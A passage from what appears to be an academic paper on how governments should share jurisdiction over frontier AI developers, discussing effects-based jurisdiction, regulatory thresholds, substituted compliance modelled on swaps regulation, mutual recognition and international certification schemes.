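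A foreign government may be less inclined to retaliate if the regulator has taken its interests seriously. But the American threats against the EU have followed large fines and digital taxes on American companies, and a written discussion of American interests would probably not have prevented them. A regulator that holds back after a threat may also encourage more threats. The EU gave way on its aviation emissions scheme although the scheme had no balancing clause, so governments can weigh foreign reactions politically even when the legal rule does not mention them.

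The best argument for balancing is that the home regulator has better access to the company. Officials in California can visit the laboratory, question its engineers and bring proceedings in a court that has power over the company. Michaels makes the related argument that authorities where the conduct occurs know more about the cost of precautions, while those where the injury occurs know more about the likely harm. A European rule that ignored California's work would waste what officials there know about the cost of precautions.

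A state that is well placed to regulate may not want to. In the first column of the model, the home state has every practical advantage and still declines to regulate, because most of the benefit goes to foreigners. Deference therefore makes sense only where the home state regulates and enforces its rules. One factor in Section 403 is how far another state may have an interest in regulating, but a government can have that interest for years without acting on it.

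Ryngaert wants courts to weigh the interests of the international community as well as those of the two states. This would help with the cases in the first column, because a court could count the people at risk in countries that are not before it. For the most dangerous models, however, the test would nearly always favour regulation, so it might as well be a fixed rule.

### When every state is affected

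An effects test made sense for the aluminium cartel because the cartel had singled out certain markets. The test is much worse at distinguishing between states when the risk is a pandemic or a worldwide cyberattack. Words such as "substantial" are meant to exclude countries with only a slight connection, but they would exclude hardly any here, because every country could show that an engineered pathogen would have substantial and foreseeable effects on its territory. Every country could therefore claim authority over every laboratory whose model might help someone make such a pathogen.

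If all those countries used their authority, developers would face the accumulated burdens Guzman describes, but on a much larger scale. Some countries would require more disclosure of dangerous findings, while others would forbid it. Governments with commercial or political motives could also cite catastrophic risk to justify claiming jurisdiction over foreign laboratories.

Defenders of the effects test can reply that only a few countries could make a frontier developer obey, because most host no developer's office, bank account or large customer base. That limits the number of conflicting orders, but the limit depends on a country's power rather than the merit of its claim. A country of ten million people would have the same legal claim as the EU but almost no means of enforcing it.

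Criddle and Fox-Decent argue that a strictly territorial rule leaves people dependent on the state where the harm originates, while unlimited effects jurisdiction lets powerful states govern everyone else. They would accept overlapping authority but require states to consult, share information and negotiate over its use. They admit that states do not yet regard this requirement as binding in competition law, where states feel free to act alone. For AI, the requirement is better understood as a proposal than as a limit that a developer could rely on in court.

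### Thresholds and comparable rules

A legislature can build some of this weighing into the rule, most simply by setting a threshold. In the model, the affected states save 40 from the larger risk and 8 from the smaller one, so a rule that applied only above an expected saving of 20 would give the right answer in both cases. But a regulator can't observe expected harm directly, so it has to use something it can count.

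Sales are easy to count but a poor measure of danger. Korea's revenue and daily-user thresholds are a reasonable way to decide which companies should appoint a local representative. If the EU used similar thresholds for its frontier duties, it would leave out a company that has only a few hundred European customers but whose model could help them attack a power grid. Training computation is a better proxy for capability, although it doesn't measure a company's connection with Europe. A rule could combine a capability threshold with a market link, as the AI Act does, and add a narrow duty that arises when any frontier model causes serious damage in the Union. That would cover the firm in Lyon without giving the EU general supervision of American research.

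Financial regulation offers a more developed design. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress brought swaps under federal regulation. Swaps are contracts to exchange payments based on, for example, an interest rate. A bank in London could create large risks for American firms, so the statute covers activities abroad, but only if they have a "direct and significant" connection with American commerce or effect on it, or if they break rules against evasion.

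The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the American agency in charge, issued guidance in 2013 that turned those words into something banks could apply. A foreign bank generally had to register if its contracts with American counterparties exceeded $8 billion in face value in a year. Under an arrangement called substituted compliance, a registered bank could follow its home country's rules in place of certain American ones if the agency had found the two comparable. The agency compared the rules one requirement at a time, looking for similar results rather than identical wording. In December 2013 it accepted parts of the rules of the EU, Japan, Australia, Canada, Hong Kong and Switzerland.

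This arrangement weighs foreign interests without asking a judge to rank them. The agency examines a foreign law once, in public, and its finding applies to every bank from that country. It also gives other governments a reason to regulate well, since good rules spare their banks a second set of duties. But it can be slow: the EU and the United States took until 2016 to settle how each would treat the other's clearing houses, which stand between the parties to a swap. They had started from similar promises, because the G20 governments had agreed in 2009 to reform these markets. No comparable agreement sets out what frontier AI rules must contain.

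The AI Act has no such mechanism for the frontier duties, but the EU could add one. The Commission might accept a risk assessment prepared for California if it covered the same dangers. It would probably not accept California's incident reporting, because Californian officials thought the Hugging Face incident fell below their threshold. On security, it would need to check whether California enforces the promises developers make in their frameworks. A developer could then get credit for some duties and still have to meet the rest under EU rules.

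California already has a limited version of this design. SB 53 lets the state designate federal incident-reporting rules that are at least as strict as its own, and developers may then comply by following those rules instead. A developer that chooses this route and breaks the federal rules also violates SB 53. The provision does not cover foreign laws, but it shows that a frontier AI statute can recognise another government's rules and still let the state enforce them.

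Substituted compliance solves only part of the problem in the model. Suppose three states each demand their own version of the safeguard, at a cost of 30 each, and the second and third versions prevent no further harm. The total cost is 90, against a benefit of 50 for the larger risk. If each state accepted the first version, the cost would fall to 30 and the world would gain 20 instead of losing 40. But if the home state has no safeguard, the other states have nothing to accept and their own rules apply. This is the right outcome for the larger risk, but not for the smaller one, which needed no rule.

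### Recognition and certification

Under mutual recognition, two governments agree to accept each other's rules or checks. The EU and the United States do this for inspections of medicine factories. By 2019 the American regulator had reviewed the inspection authorities of all the member states and could rely on their reports for most factories that make human medicines. Each side kept its own rules on which medicines to approve. Recognising inspections is easier than recognising entire laws, so this approach might suit frontier AI. An American evaluator could test a model once and give the results to both governments.

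Article 39 of the AI Act allows testing bodies in other countries to carry out official assessments of high-risk systems if the EU has an agreement with those countries. It does not cover the chapter on general-purpose models.

A transatlantic agreement on frontier AI would face a constitutional problem. The federal government can make agreements but has no frontier AI statute, and California, which has one, needs the consent of Congress to make an agreement with a foreign power. Substituted compliance avoids this problem because the EU could accept Californian assessments unilaterally and withdraw its acceptance if enforcement weakened. An agreement would bind the EU more firmly and could encourage developers to move to whichever recognised country supervised them least.

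Governments can also cooperate on cases without recognising each other's rules. In a 1991 agreement on competition law, described by Criddle and Fox-Decent, the United States and the European Communities promised to notify each other, exchange information and consider each other's interests before enforcing their laws. Either side can also ask the other to act against conduct on the other's territory, which is called positive comity. After the damage in Lyon, the EU could ask American authorities to investigate the laboratory, since the AI Office cannot enter it and they can. Such requests are a useful first step, but they are a poor substitute for a rule because the authority receiving one may refuse it.

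In a more ambitious proposal, Robert Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that an International AI Organization certify countries rather than companies. Each country would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the country's system met common standards. Certified countries would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also restrict exports of specialised chips to those countries. The proposal borrows from civil aviation, where an international body audits countries' safety oversight and each country supervises its own airlines.

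In the model, the home state loses 20 by requiring the safeguard against the larger risk, so it will require the safeguard if the trade penalty for losing certification exceeds 20. If the organisation set the standard too high, the same penalty would also make the home state adopt a safeguard that was not worth having. Certification therefore shifts the balancing of interests from the home state to the organisation that writes the standards, and the outcome depends heavily on which countries have a vote there.

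Certifying developers directly is less ambitious and has already begun in a limited form. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, an independent auditor can certify how an organisation manages its AI systems. The certificate works across borders because customers choose to rely on it. But it covers management procedures, such as who is responsible for assessing risk, so a company could hold one while training a dangerous model. To replace the frontier duties, a certificate would have to cover the model's capabilities and the security of its weights, and regulators would need access to the evidence behind it.

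An agreement on certification would also have to attract the countries that lose from it. For the larger risk, the home state would adopt the safeguard for any payment above 20, and the other states would gain by paying anything below 40. For the smaller risk, the home state could pay the others between 8 and 28 to leave its developer alone. Governments seldom make such payments in cash. Guzman explains that developing countries accepted stronger intellectual property rules in the 1990s after negotiators moved the subject to the world trade talks, where rich countries could offer trade concessions in return. Access to chips or markets might serve the same purpose for AI.

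Linking subjects in this way can also help negotiators pass a bad agreement. According to Guzman, Stephan fears that officials want an agreement for its own sake, and that it then becomes hard to update. Guzman replies that every country has to consent, which already blocks many good agreements, so a modest bias towards agreeing may do more good than harm. The worry about updating is more serious for AI than for intellectual property. A standard that defined a frontier model by the computing power used in 2023 could soon cover many ordinary models or miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently, and every member might have to agree before it could be corrected. Consent is also hard to get. World trade negotiators tried to write common competition rules from the mid-1990s and gave up in 2003. Criddle and Fox-Decent recount that developing countries feared the burden and the United States feared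 weak standards.
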